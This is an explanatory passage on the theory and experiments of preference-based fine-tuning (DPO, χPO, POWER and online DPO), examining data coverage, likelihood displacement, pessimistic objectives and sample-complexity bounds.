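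For summarization, they used two sizes of the open model Pythia and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries. They first trained each model on human-written summaries, then ran DPO or HyPO for one pass over about 93,000 comparisons, with three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries of 600 posts. For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the public UltraFeedback dataset. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports win rates with and without a correction for length, and on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations.

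| Experiment | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1.4B | Win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| | KL from π_ref | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | Win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL from π_ref | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| | MT-Bench average | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarization results fit the theory well. The extra penalty both kept the policy closer to π_ref and improved the summaries. At 1.4 billion parameters, the four-point gain is less than twice the standard deviation across seeds (about 2.5 points for each method), but the six-point gain at 2.8 billion is clearer. After five passes through the data, the larger model had also drifted much further from π_ref when trained with DPO than with HyPO.

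The chat results are harder to interpret because HyPO was also trained with a penalty on long responses, so the KL penalty may not explain all of its advantage over DPO. On MT-Bench, HyPO only matched the untrained model's score (8.10), while DPO lowered it. Sampling also makes HyPO slower. One pass through the chat data took 18 hours, compared with 3 hours for DPO.

HyPO still had a lower win rate on TL;DR than PPO had in earlier work. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory does not fully explain why online RLHF works, and suggest that a separately learned reward model may generalize better than the one implied by DPO.

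The KL values support a similar conclusion. A divergence of 49 nats means that a typical summary from the HyPO policy is around 10²¹ times more likely under that policy than under π_ref. Measured by density ratios, the dataset covers neither of the trained policies. Both still write usable summaries, so they must be generalizing from the responses in the data to similar ones.

### Raising a response that is not in the data

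DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its dataset, so the probability of other responses must rise. Song and colleagues argue that this can be desirable when the best response is missing from the data. They give an example with three responses, each described by two features: y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (½, ½) and y₃ = (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and so is each policy's log-probability, up to a constant. The reference policy gives each response probability ⅓, but the dataset contains only comparisons between y₁ and y₂.

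Suppose the reward weights are [1, 10], so that the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The learner can infer from the comparisons that y₂ is better than y₁ by 4.5 points. Going from y₂ to y₃ changes the features by the same amount as going from y₁ to y₂, so the learner concludes that y₃ is better than y₂ by another 4.5. With β = 1, the resulting policy produces y₃ 98.9% of the time, y₂ 1.1% and y₁ 0.01%. The drop in y₂ from 33% is correct even though y₂ usually wins in the dataset, because y₃ has a higher reward.

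The paper gives the weights as [10, 1], but the example does not work with these values. The rewards become 10, 5.5 and 1, the best response is y₁, and training raises the probability of y₁ to 98.9% while that of y₃ falls to almost zero. In the version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Song and colleagues turned the example into the proof of a proposition and kept the same weights. The proposition claims only that some such dataset exists, and it is correct once the two weights are swapped.

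A simulation by Song and colleagues gave the result expected from the corrected example. It used 100 responses with 16 features each, and 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not one of the 50, yet both RLHF and DPO raised its probability while lowering the average log probability of preferred responses in the data.

They then removed the shared features, so that a comparison gave no information about responses outside it. They used 500 responses with random rewards, and the data covered half of them. They report that DPO increased the average probability of the uncovered half, although the data contained no evidence that those responses were good.

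That last result is puzzling. Suppose the policy has one independent score per response, starts out uniform and learns by plain gradient descent. Each comparison raises the winner's score by as much as it lowers the loser's, and leaves the uncovered scores unchanged. As the covered scores spread out, the sum of their exponentials can only grow, so the uncovered responses should lose probability. The reported increase must come from another detail of the set-up, such as the optimizer. This is consistent with the counterexample, in which the loss does not determine the probability of C, so it depends on the details of training.

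### When probability moves to the wrong response

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In a language model, where the probability goes depends largely on how the network represents words.

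Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples, or the supervised training that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and allowing only one-token answers. Displacement still occurred in every run. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 during training, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

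A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This can also raise the score of a third token, such as "Yes". Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), and a step of length 1 in this direction lowers the score of "No" by 1, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The step reduces the loss because it raises "No" relative to "Never", but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

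The geometry is the same as in Song and colleagues' example. The loser, the winner and an unseen response lie on a line, and training moves probability along it, past the winner. If the reward keeps rising in that direction, the model ends up with a response better than any in its data. If the line instead runs from "Never" through "No" to "Yes", the model ends up with the opposite of what the labeller wanted. The comparisons alone cannot distinguish these cases, because none includes the unseen response.

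Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test set of such requests, instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Their analysis suggests that the risk is greatest when the two responses in a pair are similar in the model's internal representation. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

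CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖².

H₊ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected one. A pair with a high score is likely to cause displacement. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred response. The derivation assumes that the internal vectors can be adjusted freely, which isn't true in a real network, but the filter's success suggests that the derivation captures something important.

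The analysis covers pairs sampled from the model as well as pairs from other sources. Collecting a single batch of the model's own samples before training therefore does not protect against displacement.

### Flat losses and weak coverage

The shape of the loss also affects how much coverage DPO needs. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) studies DPO, IPO and related methods as ordinary loss minimization on a fixed dataset. Its guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient C and on the curvature c of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the policy moves away from the minimum. If a policy's loss is within ε of the minimum, its average squared error on the data is at most of order ε/c, and its error under the best policy is at most of order C · ε/c. Halving c therefore weakens the guarantee as much as doubling C.

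DPO's logistic loss has high curvature at the start of training and almost none once the policy separates winners from losers by a wide margin. The same flattening of the Bradley-Terry curve appeared as a separate factor in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee. IPO's squared loss has constant curvature.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the logistic and squared losses on TL;DR with a T5 model of 770 million parameters, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the summaries with those of the initial model. The summaries improved at a similar rate with both losses at first. With the logistic loss, their quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its best level. By the end of the DPO run, the log ratios of winners and losers differed by 73 on average, compared with only about 5 for the squared loss. Multiplied by β = 0.1, the DPO difference gives a margin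 of 7.3, where the curvature of the logistic loss is about 0.0007, down from 0.25 at the start. In the bound, this decline has the same effect as a coverage coefficient nearly 400 times larger, although the dataset has not changed.

This guarantee requires coverage of only the best policy, which seems to contradict the result of Song and colleagues. The difference arises partly because Agarwal and colleagues also assume that every policy gives every response at least some minimum probability. The best policy therefore produces every response occasionally, so data that cover it in the sense of density ratios must also contain every response.

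The two papers also measure failure differently. Agarwal and colleagues use KL(π⋆ || π), which is large when the trained policy gives little probability to responses that the best policy would produce. In the three-response counterexample this divergence is only 0.1 nats, because A and B remain almost as likely as they should be, so the policy is nearly perfect by this measure. Song and colleagues use the objective J, which also includes an infinite penalty for the 9.5% probability that has gone to C.

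Changing the loss cannot make up for responses missing from the data. IPO's squared loss kept training stable on TL;DR, but in the counterexample IPO leaves the probability of C as undetermined as DPO does.

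## Training cautiously on a dataset with gaps

DPO may fail on a fixed dataset because the comparisons lack the necessary information or because the algorithm doesn't make good use of the information they contain. Huang and colleagues give an example in which both happen.

Suppose π_ref writes response A 50% of the time, D 49.9% of the time, and B and C 0.05% of the time each. A has reward ½ and D has reward 0. One of B and C has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner does not know which. About 13.5% of datasets with 1,000 pairs from π_ref contain neither B nor C. With such a dataset, the learner can find the best response only by luck, but it can still learn that A beats D, and a policy that always writes A earns ½. If the learner chooses C and the good response is B, it earns almost nothing, a loss that a better algorithm would have avoided by choosing A.

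We can therefore expect a learner with a fixed dataset to do only about as well as the best policy the data cover, and a good algorithm should at least achieve that.

### Judging each policy by its worst case

Offline reinforcement learning does this through pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. In the example, always writing A earns ½ whichever rare response is good, while always writing C might earn 0, so a pessimistic learner writes A.

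To see why this helps in general, take the set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well, and let L(π) be the lowest average reward that any of them gives to π. (As in the pairwise coefficient, L measures reward relative to a baseline policy.) If the true reward is in the set, the policy π̂ with the highest L satisfies

true reward of π̂ ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π⋆) ≥ true reward of π⋆ − width(π⋆),

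where width(π⋆) is the difference between the highest and lowest values the set allows for π⋆. Only the uncertainty about π⋆ appears in the result, so other policies can be as uncertain as they like. This is why pessimism needs only single-policy coverage.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this out for rewards that are linear in known features. They fit the feature weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood and consider all weights within a certain distance b of them. The worst case then has a simple formula:

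L(π) = vᵀθ̂ − b · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The first term is the estimated advantage of π over the baseline. The second is the linear coverage coefficient C_lin multiplied by b, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In the earlier example where each response contained zero, one or two correct facts, v was 1.44 and C_lin about 2.0. If the estimated value of a fact is 1 and b is 0.1, the pessimistic advantage is 1.44 − 0.2 = 1.24.

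Zhan and colleagues' method doesn't need the list of features. It allows any class of reward functions, keeps those whose likelihood is close to the best, and chooses the policy whose worst case across them is best. But for a neural network, nobody can write down the set of all weights that fit the data well, and the algorithm would have to search that set again for every policy it considers. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, judge both methods impractical for language models for this reason.

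### A stronger penalty than KL

Penalizing a policy for moving away from π_ref takes much less computation than searching over reward functions, and it discourages some of the same policies. The KL penalty discourages them too weakly. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability onto a response that π_ref writes once in a million attempts. The KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.11 in units of reward. But the average density ratio C is about 10,000, so an error in the learned reward can be √C = 100 times larger under the policy than on the data. A χ² penalty with the same β would be about 500.

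Huang and colleagues therefore add the χ² divergence to the KL penalty. With z = π/π_ref, the mixed penalty is the average under π_ref of

f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so r − β · f′(z) must be the same for all responses to a prompt. The derivative is f′(z) = z + log z, and therefore

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a term that depends only on x.

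The last term cancels in a comparison, as it does in DPO. The result is χPO, which replaces log z in the DPO loss with the link function φ(z) = z + log z:

L(π) = −E[log σ(clip(βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l)))].

Here z_w and z_l are the density ratios of the winner and the loser. When true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the clip limits the difference to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max, so an implausibly large gap does not lower the loss any further. Apart from the clip, the change to DPO takes one line of code.

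The χ² penalty alone would not work, because its optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation for the reward then no longer holds. The KL term prevents this because its logarithm falls without limit as z approaches zero, and it would do so even with a much smaller weight.

The new link limits how much the policy can raise any response's probability relative to π_ref. Density ratios average to 1 under π_ref, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and its φ is at most 1. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the φ values of two responses can differ by at most 10, so no φ exceeds 11 and no ratio exceeds about 8.8. The paper's general bound is of order 1 + R_max/β, which is 11 here. With KL alone, the same argument gives a bound of e^10, or about 22,000, on the ratio.

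The mixed penalty would have prevented the earlier RLHF failure, in which one wrong reward raised the probability of a bad response from 0.01% to 69%. With the same β of 0.1, it would have kept that probability below 0.1%.

The table shows both penalties in the four-response example, when B is the good response but the learner wrongly believes it is C.

| β | A, KL alone | C, KL alone | True reward, KL alone | A, mixed | C, mixed | True reward, mixed |
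|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.43 | 96% | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 91% | 1% | 0.46 | 79% | 0.2% | 0.40 |

With KL alone, a small β lets the policy move too much probability to C, while a large β leaves too much on D. No value of β gives a true reward above about 0.47. The mixed penalty allows a small β without the shift to C, although at β = 0.2 it restricts the policy more than KL does.

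The limit on density ratios also applies to good responses. In the first section's example, a response two points better than the alternative had a reference probability of one in a million, and the best policy under KL produced it 99.8% of the time. Under the mixed penalty with the same β of 0.1, the response's probability reaches only about 18 in a million. A limit of 8.8 on the density ratios of whole responses also keeps the KL divergence below 2.2 nats. The policies in Song and colleagues' summarization experiments were between 27 and 69 nats from π_ref, so a policy within the limit would have changed far less than preference-trained models often do.

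### The guarantee and what it costs

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the expected true reward of the χPO policy falls short of that of any comparison policy π⋆ by at most a constant times

V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(C⋆ · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

C⋆ is the average density ratio of π⋆ alone, so this is a single-policy guarantee. The number of comparisons is n, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. V_max bounds the gap between the implied rewards of any two responses and is at least R_max. The proof assumes that the compared responses were sampled from π_ref, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the model can represent the optimal policy.

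The proof also shows why, with the χ² term, a badly covered policy can gain only a little from errors in its favour. Let ε be the typical error in the implied reward gaps on the data. The learner can overrate a policy with average density ratio C by about √C · ε, while the χ² penalty subtracts about βC. The difference, √C · ε − βC, is never more than ε²/(4β), however large C is. The KL penalty subtracts at most β log C, which √C · ε eventually exceeds as C grows.

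The factor e^(2R_max) has the largest effect on the number of comparisons needed, which grows with the square of this factor. The factor is 7.4 when R_max is 1 and 403 when R_max is 3, so the second case needs about 3,000 times as many comparisons. Much of this increase comes from the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve, and Huang and colleagues consider the exponential dependence on R_max intrinsic to that model.

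The guarantee also depends on the choice of β. The penalty on π⋆ is about βC⋆, so the best β is proportional to ε/√C⋆, but nobody knows C⋆ in advance. We can still choose β and get a guarantee without knowing C⋆, but the bound on the shortfall then grows in proportion to C⋆ instead of √C⋆. If C⋆ is 100, the bound is ten times larger, and bringing it back down would take a hundred times as many comparisons.

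### Can a supervised loss do the same job?

A simpler proposal keeps the DPO loss and adds a supervised term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to known responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, and Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive it from pessimism and prove single-policy guarantees for it. They start from a game in which the learner picks a policy π and an adversary then picks a reward r to make that policy look bad:

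max over π, min over r, of α · (E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π || π_ref)) + L(r).

L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of r on the comparisons, which penalizes the adversary for choosing a reward that fits the data badly. The number α sets how much weight the adversary's objective gives to lowering the policy's score.

This game is hard to solve for a language model, but it becomes easy if the adversary moves first. The learner then answers with the known solution for a given reward, and the whole problem reduces to

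DPO loss − αβ · E_ref[log π(y | x)].

In practice, the extra term is usually the log probability of the preferred responses in the dataset.

Swapping the order of moves does not change the value of the game if the class of rewards is convex, meaning that any mixture of two rewards in the class is also in the class. Cen and colleagues use linear rewards, which form a convex class. A class of neural networks is generally not convex, and Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail.

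The four-response example shows why. When the data contain neither B nor C, the learner cannot tell the reward that favours B from the one that favours C. If the learner must move first, it writes A, since writing either rare response could earn nothing. If the adversary moves first, its best choice would be the average of the two rewards, which gives A, B and C ½ each. The learner's best answer would again be to write A, because π_ref writes A a thousand times as often as B or C. But the class contains only the two original rewards, so the adversary has to pick one of them, and with a small β the learner answers by writing the rare response that reward favours. Increasing α makes no difference, because the supervised term has the same value whichever rare response the learner writes.

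Huang and colleagues extend the example to two prompts and prove that, with probability at least 6%, the shortfall is at least 1/16 for small β and at least of order 1/log n for larger β. Halving a shortfall of order 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons, n. The χPO guarantee for the same problem is of order 1/√n, so halving it requires four times as many comparisons.

This result rules out a general proof that the supervised loss works, but it is much weaker evidence of how the method performs on a real model. A network can represent far more than two rewards, and nobody has shown how much its lack of convexity matters in practice. The example also depends on an unlucky choice between two rewards that fit the data equally well. *Sail into the Headwind* raises a related objection to using the example as evidence against DPO, which is that the parameters for B and C change although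 no sample contains either, and gradient training would not change them. This objection holds if each response has its own parameter, but responses in a language model share parameters, and unseen responses gained probability in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

### Tests on real models

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarization task, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors.

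| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker, where DPO deteriorates or collapses. That makes χPO safer for someone who cannot tune carefully, but the experiment does not clearly show that it beats a well-tuned DPO. The same β also imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, so the two methods are not equally cautious at equal β.

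The assumption that π_ref wrote the data also matters, since practitioners often train on pairs from other models. *Sail into the Headwind* gives an example in which the initial model writes three responses equally often, but the dataset covers the best one well and contains a bad one only once. The bad response can win that single comparison by luck, since a response one point worse than its rival wins 27% of the time. DPO loses more than 0.15 in reward with probability at least about 10%, and so does χPO if β is at most ⅓. The χ² penalty does not help because it measures distance from the initial model, which writes the bad response often, and does not depend on how rare that response is in the data.

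The method proposed there, POWER, uses a similar game against an adversary but replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term that gives long responses less weight. Its guarantee is based on coverage by the actual data source, though turning the game into a single loss again requires conditions on the reward class. The full method, POWER-DL, also gradually adjusts the labels of rarely compared pairs so that these pairs barely change the model. This protects a good initial model when an unlucky label marks one of its best responses as the loser, which POWER alone does not do.

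Rashidinejad and Tian, who wrote the paper, also tested the methods on Llama-3-8B in four settings. In two, they trained a base model on existing pairs, about 7,000 from HelpSteer2 or 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the other two, they started from the Instruct model, used it to sample several responses to each prompt, and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

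| Setting | Before training | DPO | DPO + supervised loss | χPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pairs, HelpSteer2 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 31.5% |
| Existing pairs, UltraFeedback | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.1% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| Own samples, HelpSteer2 prompts | 33.4% | 40.9% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Own samples, UltraFeedback prompts | 33.4% | 44.2% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 49.0% |

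χPO falls well below DPO on existing pairs but roughly matches it on the model's own samples. This is what one would expect if the χ² penalty helps only when π_ref wrote the data. The settings also differ in their starting models, however, so the table cannot isolate the cause. The supervised loss shows no consistent benefit over DPO. POWER-DL leads in every row, in a comparison run by its inventors.

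### Preferences that follow no reward

Everything so far assumes the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be circular, there may be no best response, so theorists look instead for a minimax winner, a policy whose win rate against its strongest opponent is as high as possible. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can rely on single-policy coverage alone in this setting. They construct two problems, each with a minimax winner whose density ratio is at most 2, and show that any algorithm's error on one of them stays above a fixed level however many comparisons the dataset contains.

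For example, suppose π_ref writes responses A and B half the time each and never writes C, and that A and B beat each other equally often. In one world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B. In the other, B beats C 75% of the time and C always beats A. Always writing A is a minimax winner in the first world, and always writing B is one in the second. Both policies have a density ratio of 2 relative to π_ref, but the comparisons look the same in both worlds because they never include C. A learner that knew which world it was in could guarantee a win rate of at least 50% against any opponent, but without that knowledge it can guarantee only about 42%, by writing each response a third of the time.

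Under Bradley-Terry this could not happen, because a tie between A and B would mean they have the same reward, and so the same chance of beating C. Without a reward, a learner needs to know how a policy performs against opponents, including ones missing from the data. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO that works under an intermediate condition, which requires the data to cover a nearly best reply to any policy the learner might choose.

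### Adding ratings to the labels

A label records which response won but not by how much, so a narrow win looks the same as an overwhelming one. Some datasets also contain ratings. UltraFeedback, for example, has scores from GPT-4. Viano and colleagues use the gap between two ratings in a method called RDPO, whose loss for each pair is

−log σ(β · [log z_w − log z_l] − (β/β₁) · [rating of winner − rating of loser]).

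A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. If β₁ equals β, the loss assigns the winner at least a 50% chance of being preferred only when the policy's implied reward gap is at least as large as the rating gap. The policy must therefore raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's by more when the ratings are far apart than when they are close.

Their bound on the shortfall is of order √(C_max · min(E_labels, E_ratings)). Here E_labels is the squared-error term in the usual DPO bound, E_ratings is the average squared error of the rating gaps, and C_max is the largest average density ratio of any policy in the class. Accurate ratings can therefore speed up learning, and inaccurate ones need not make the bound worse than DPO's. But the right β₁ depends on both errors, which are usually unknown.

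A second method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared loss on the rating gaps to the ordinary DPO loss. If the rating errors are normally distributed with a small variance, its bound depends only polynomially on R_max and avoids the exponential factor that limits learning from labels alone. The method can also use pairs without ratings.

Viano and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. When they swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO's performance barely dropped with β₁ = 1/10 but fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40. ML-RDPO still outperformed DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

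Ratings make the comparisons in a dataset more informative but do not fill its gaps, and the RDPO bound still contains the all-policy coefficient C_max. Viano and colleagues can replace C_max with the coefficient of the best policy by adding a χ² penalty, provided that the responses in the dataset were sampled from π_ref. But they found that this penalty could make training numerically unstable. One likely reason is that the χ² link contains the density ratio itself as well as its logarithm, and the ratio can be very large for a long response.

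## How sampling from the current model improves coverage

New comparisons can fill some of the gaps in a fixed dataset. In every round, online DPO collects comparisons between responses sampled from the current policy. Much of the theory of online preference learning concerns algorithms that also search for informative responses, but Kim and colleagues explain why online DPO can help without this search. In their analysis, each round brings the policy closer to the best policy π⋆. A closer policy covers π⋆ better, which makes the next batch of comparisons more informative. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

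### Online DPO step by step

The version they analyse starts from π_ref. In each round, the algorithm samples two independent responses to each of n prompts from the current policy, and the labeller picks the better one. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss on these n pairs then becomes the current policy, and the algorithm discards the batch. In practice, a round can be as long as a full pass through the prompts or as short as a single training step.

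The policy that generates the responses changes from round to round, but the reference policy in the DPO loss stays the same. Kim and colleagues warn against replacing it with the latest policy. Suppose response A's reward is 0.1 above response B's, β is 0.1, and the two are equally likely under π_ref. With a fixed reference, the odds of A against B settle at about 2.7 to 1, as they should. If the latest policy replaces the reference each round, the odds are multiplied by about 2.7 every time. They reach 148 to 1 after five rounds and keep growing.

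### Why a nearer policy gives better data

The analysis covers policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩),

where φ(x, y) is a vector of d known features with length at most 1, and θ holds d weights. The reference policy has θ = 0. The best policy has unknown weights θ⋆ with length at most R, so R is also the largest possible error at the start.

Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features when π writes the responses, computed for each prompt and averaged over prompts. In this notation, Kim and colleagues' coverage coefficient for a sampling policy π is the smallest C for which

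V(π⋆) ⪯ C · V(π).

The inequality must hold in every direction of feature space. Variance is a natural measure here because a comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses, and the average squared difference between two independent samples is twice the variance.

The local version, C(r), is the largest coefficient of any policy whose weights are within a distance r of θ⋆. At r = 0 it is 1, since a policy covers itself perfectly. Moving the weights by r changes the exponent for any response by at most r, and the logarithm of the normalizing constant by at most r, so the density ratio is at most e^(2r). C(r) is therefore also at most e^(2r), because C is never larger than the maximum density ratio.

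To see what one round achieves, suppose the current policy is within r of θ⋆. Fitting n pairs makes the predicted win probabilities accurate on the current policy's own samples, with an average squared error of order d/n. Because rewards are bounded, the Bradley-Terry curve is never completely flat, so accurate win probabilities imply accurate reward gaps. These gaps are accurate where the current policy's features vary. Multiplying the squared error by C(r) gives a bound on the error where the features of π⋆ vary, which in turn limits how far the new weights can be from θ⋆. Up to a logarithmic factor and a constant, the result is

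(new radius)² = ξ · C(r), with ξ ≈ d · e^(4βR) / (λβ²n).

Here λ is the smallest variance of the features under π⋆ in any direction. If n is large enough, the new radius is smaller, which makes C smaller in the next round.

### Following the error through five rounds

A simplified calculation treats this bound as the actual error and sets C(r) to its upper limit, e^(2r). Suppose the initial radius is 3 and the batches are large enough to give ξ = 0.005. The last column of the table shows the radius if every batch comes from π_ref and the learner keeps all of them.

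| Batch | C(r) before this batch, on-policy | Radius after it, on-policy | Radius after it, all batches from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.095 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.078 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.076 | 0.64 |

The first batch is the same in both cases, but for the second the coefficient is 17 instead of 403. The learner that samples only from π_ref would need about 334 batches instead of four to reach a radius of 0.078.

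With ξ = 0.03, which corresponds to batches one-sixth as large, the radius after the first round would be 3.48. This is larger than the initial 3, so the bound guarantees no progress. The first round shrinks the radius only if ξ is below 0.022. Six small batches contain as many labels as one large batch, but the bound still guarantees no progress because the algorithm discards each batch before collecting the next. A version that accumulates pairs, such as the one Xie and colleagues use, would at least keep the information from earlier batches.

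The calculation leaves out the constants, which are large. With ten features, the theorem's full formula requires about 15 billion comparisons per round to reach ξ = 0.005, even in the most favourable case (λ = 1/10), with R = 3, β = 1/3, four rounds and a 5% chance of failure. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the required number of comparisons grows, but not for choosing a batch size.

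### What a fixed dataset cannot achieve

The last column of the table is an upper bound on the error, and a cleverer learner might do better with the same data. Kim and colleagues rule this out in the worst case. They consider a single prompt with d possible responses and a target policy that writes all of them about equally often, while π_ref writes at least one very rarely. Here C(R) grows exponentially with R, though more slowly than e^(2R). For any method that learns only from n pairs sampled from π_ref, some target of this kind leaves an expected error of at least order √(C/n), where C stands for C(R). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at least on the order of

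C/ε² comparisons.

Online DPO needs a total of order

R²/ε² or C · ln(R/ε), whichever is larger,

leaving out further logarithms and factors that depend on the number of features. With R = 3, C = 403 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give about 40,000 comparisons for the fixed dataset and 1,400 for online DPO.

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation in overhead, because C is multiplied by ln(R/ε) instead of 1/ε². The total saving is more limited. Once ε is small, both totals grow in proportion to 1/ε², so their ratio levels off at C/R², which is 45 in the example. This ratio can be far larger when β is small. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and β = 0.1, then R can be 10, and the upper limit on C is e^20, or about 485 million.

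On-policy sampling does not remove the dependence on C, because the first batch comes from π_ref and must contain on the order of C comparisons before coverage starts to improve. Online DPO has to meet this requirement about once per round, whereas a fixed dataset has to meet it again for every gain in precision.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) had already found a two-stage version of this effect. The first stage collects a batch of comparisons proportional in size to D²/β², where D is a coverage coefficient. This batch is enough to estimate the reward of every response to within about β. The policy fitted to that reward then covers the policies that matter with a density ratio of at most e⁴, or about 55. D therefore adds to the number of comparisons needed instead of multiplying it.

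*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also does without deliberate exploration. If the learner always samples from the policy that looks best under its current estimates, its total shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. The proof relies on the KL penalty, which limits the density ratio of every candidate for the best policy relative to π_ref. But that limit can be as high as the 485 million above, so the constant multiplying log T may be very large.

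### What the result assumes

Kim and colleagues' theorem assumes that policies are linear in known features, that π⋆ is one of these policies, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that training finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss in each round. If π⋆ is outside this class, an extra error remains. They also assume that C(r) grows in a regular way, which is a mild condition because the upper limit e^(2r) satisfies it.

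The bound on rewards matters more. Two responses can differ in reward by up to 2βR, and the comparison of totals above assumes that βR is about 1, which makes the factor e^(4βR) in ξ about 55. If βR is 3, the factor is about 160,000.

The labels must also reflect the true preferences; otherwise the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead. The common practice of labelling new samples with a reward model trained on a fixed dataset does not meet this condition. Online training often outperforms offline training even with such a reward model, so improved coverage cannot be the whole explanation. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the advantage to the separate preference model, which iterative methods have and offline DPO lacks. It examines whether offline training could use the information in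 that model without online data. The two explanations are compatible but imply different remedies.

### Large batches at the beginning and the end

The number of comparisons needed to reduce the radius by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r². With C(r) = e^(2r), this expression is 45 at a radius of 3, 7.4 at a radius of 1, and 122 at a radius of 0.1. Early rounds need more comparisons than middle rounds because coverage is poor, and late rounds need more because a small error is hard to detect in noisy labels, even with good coverage.

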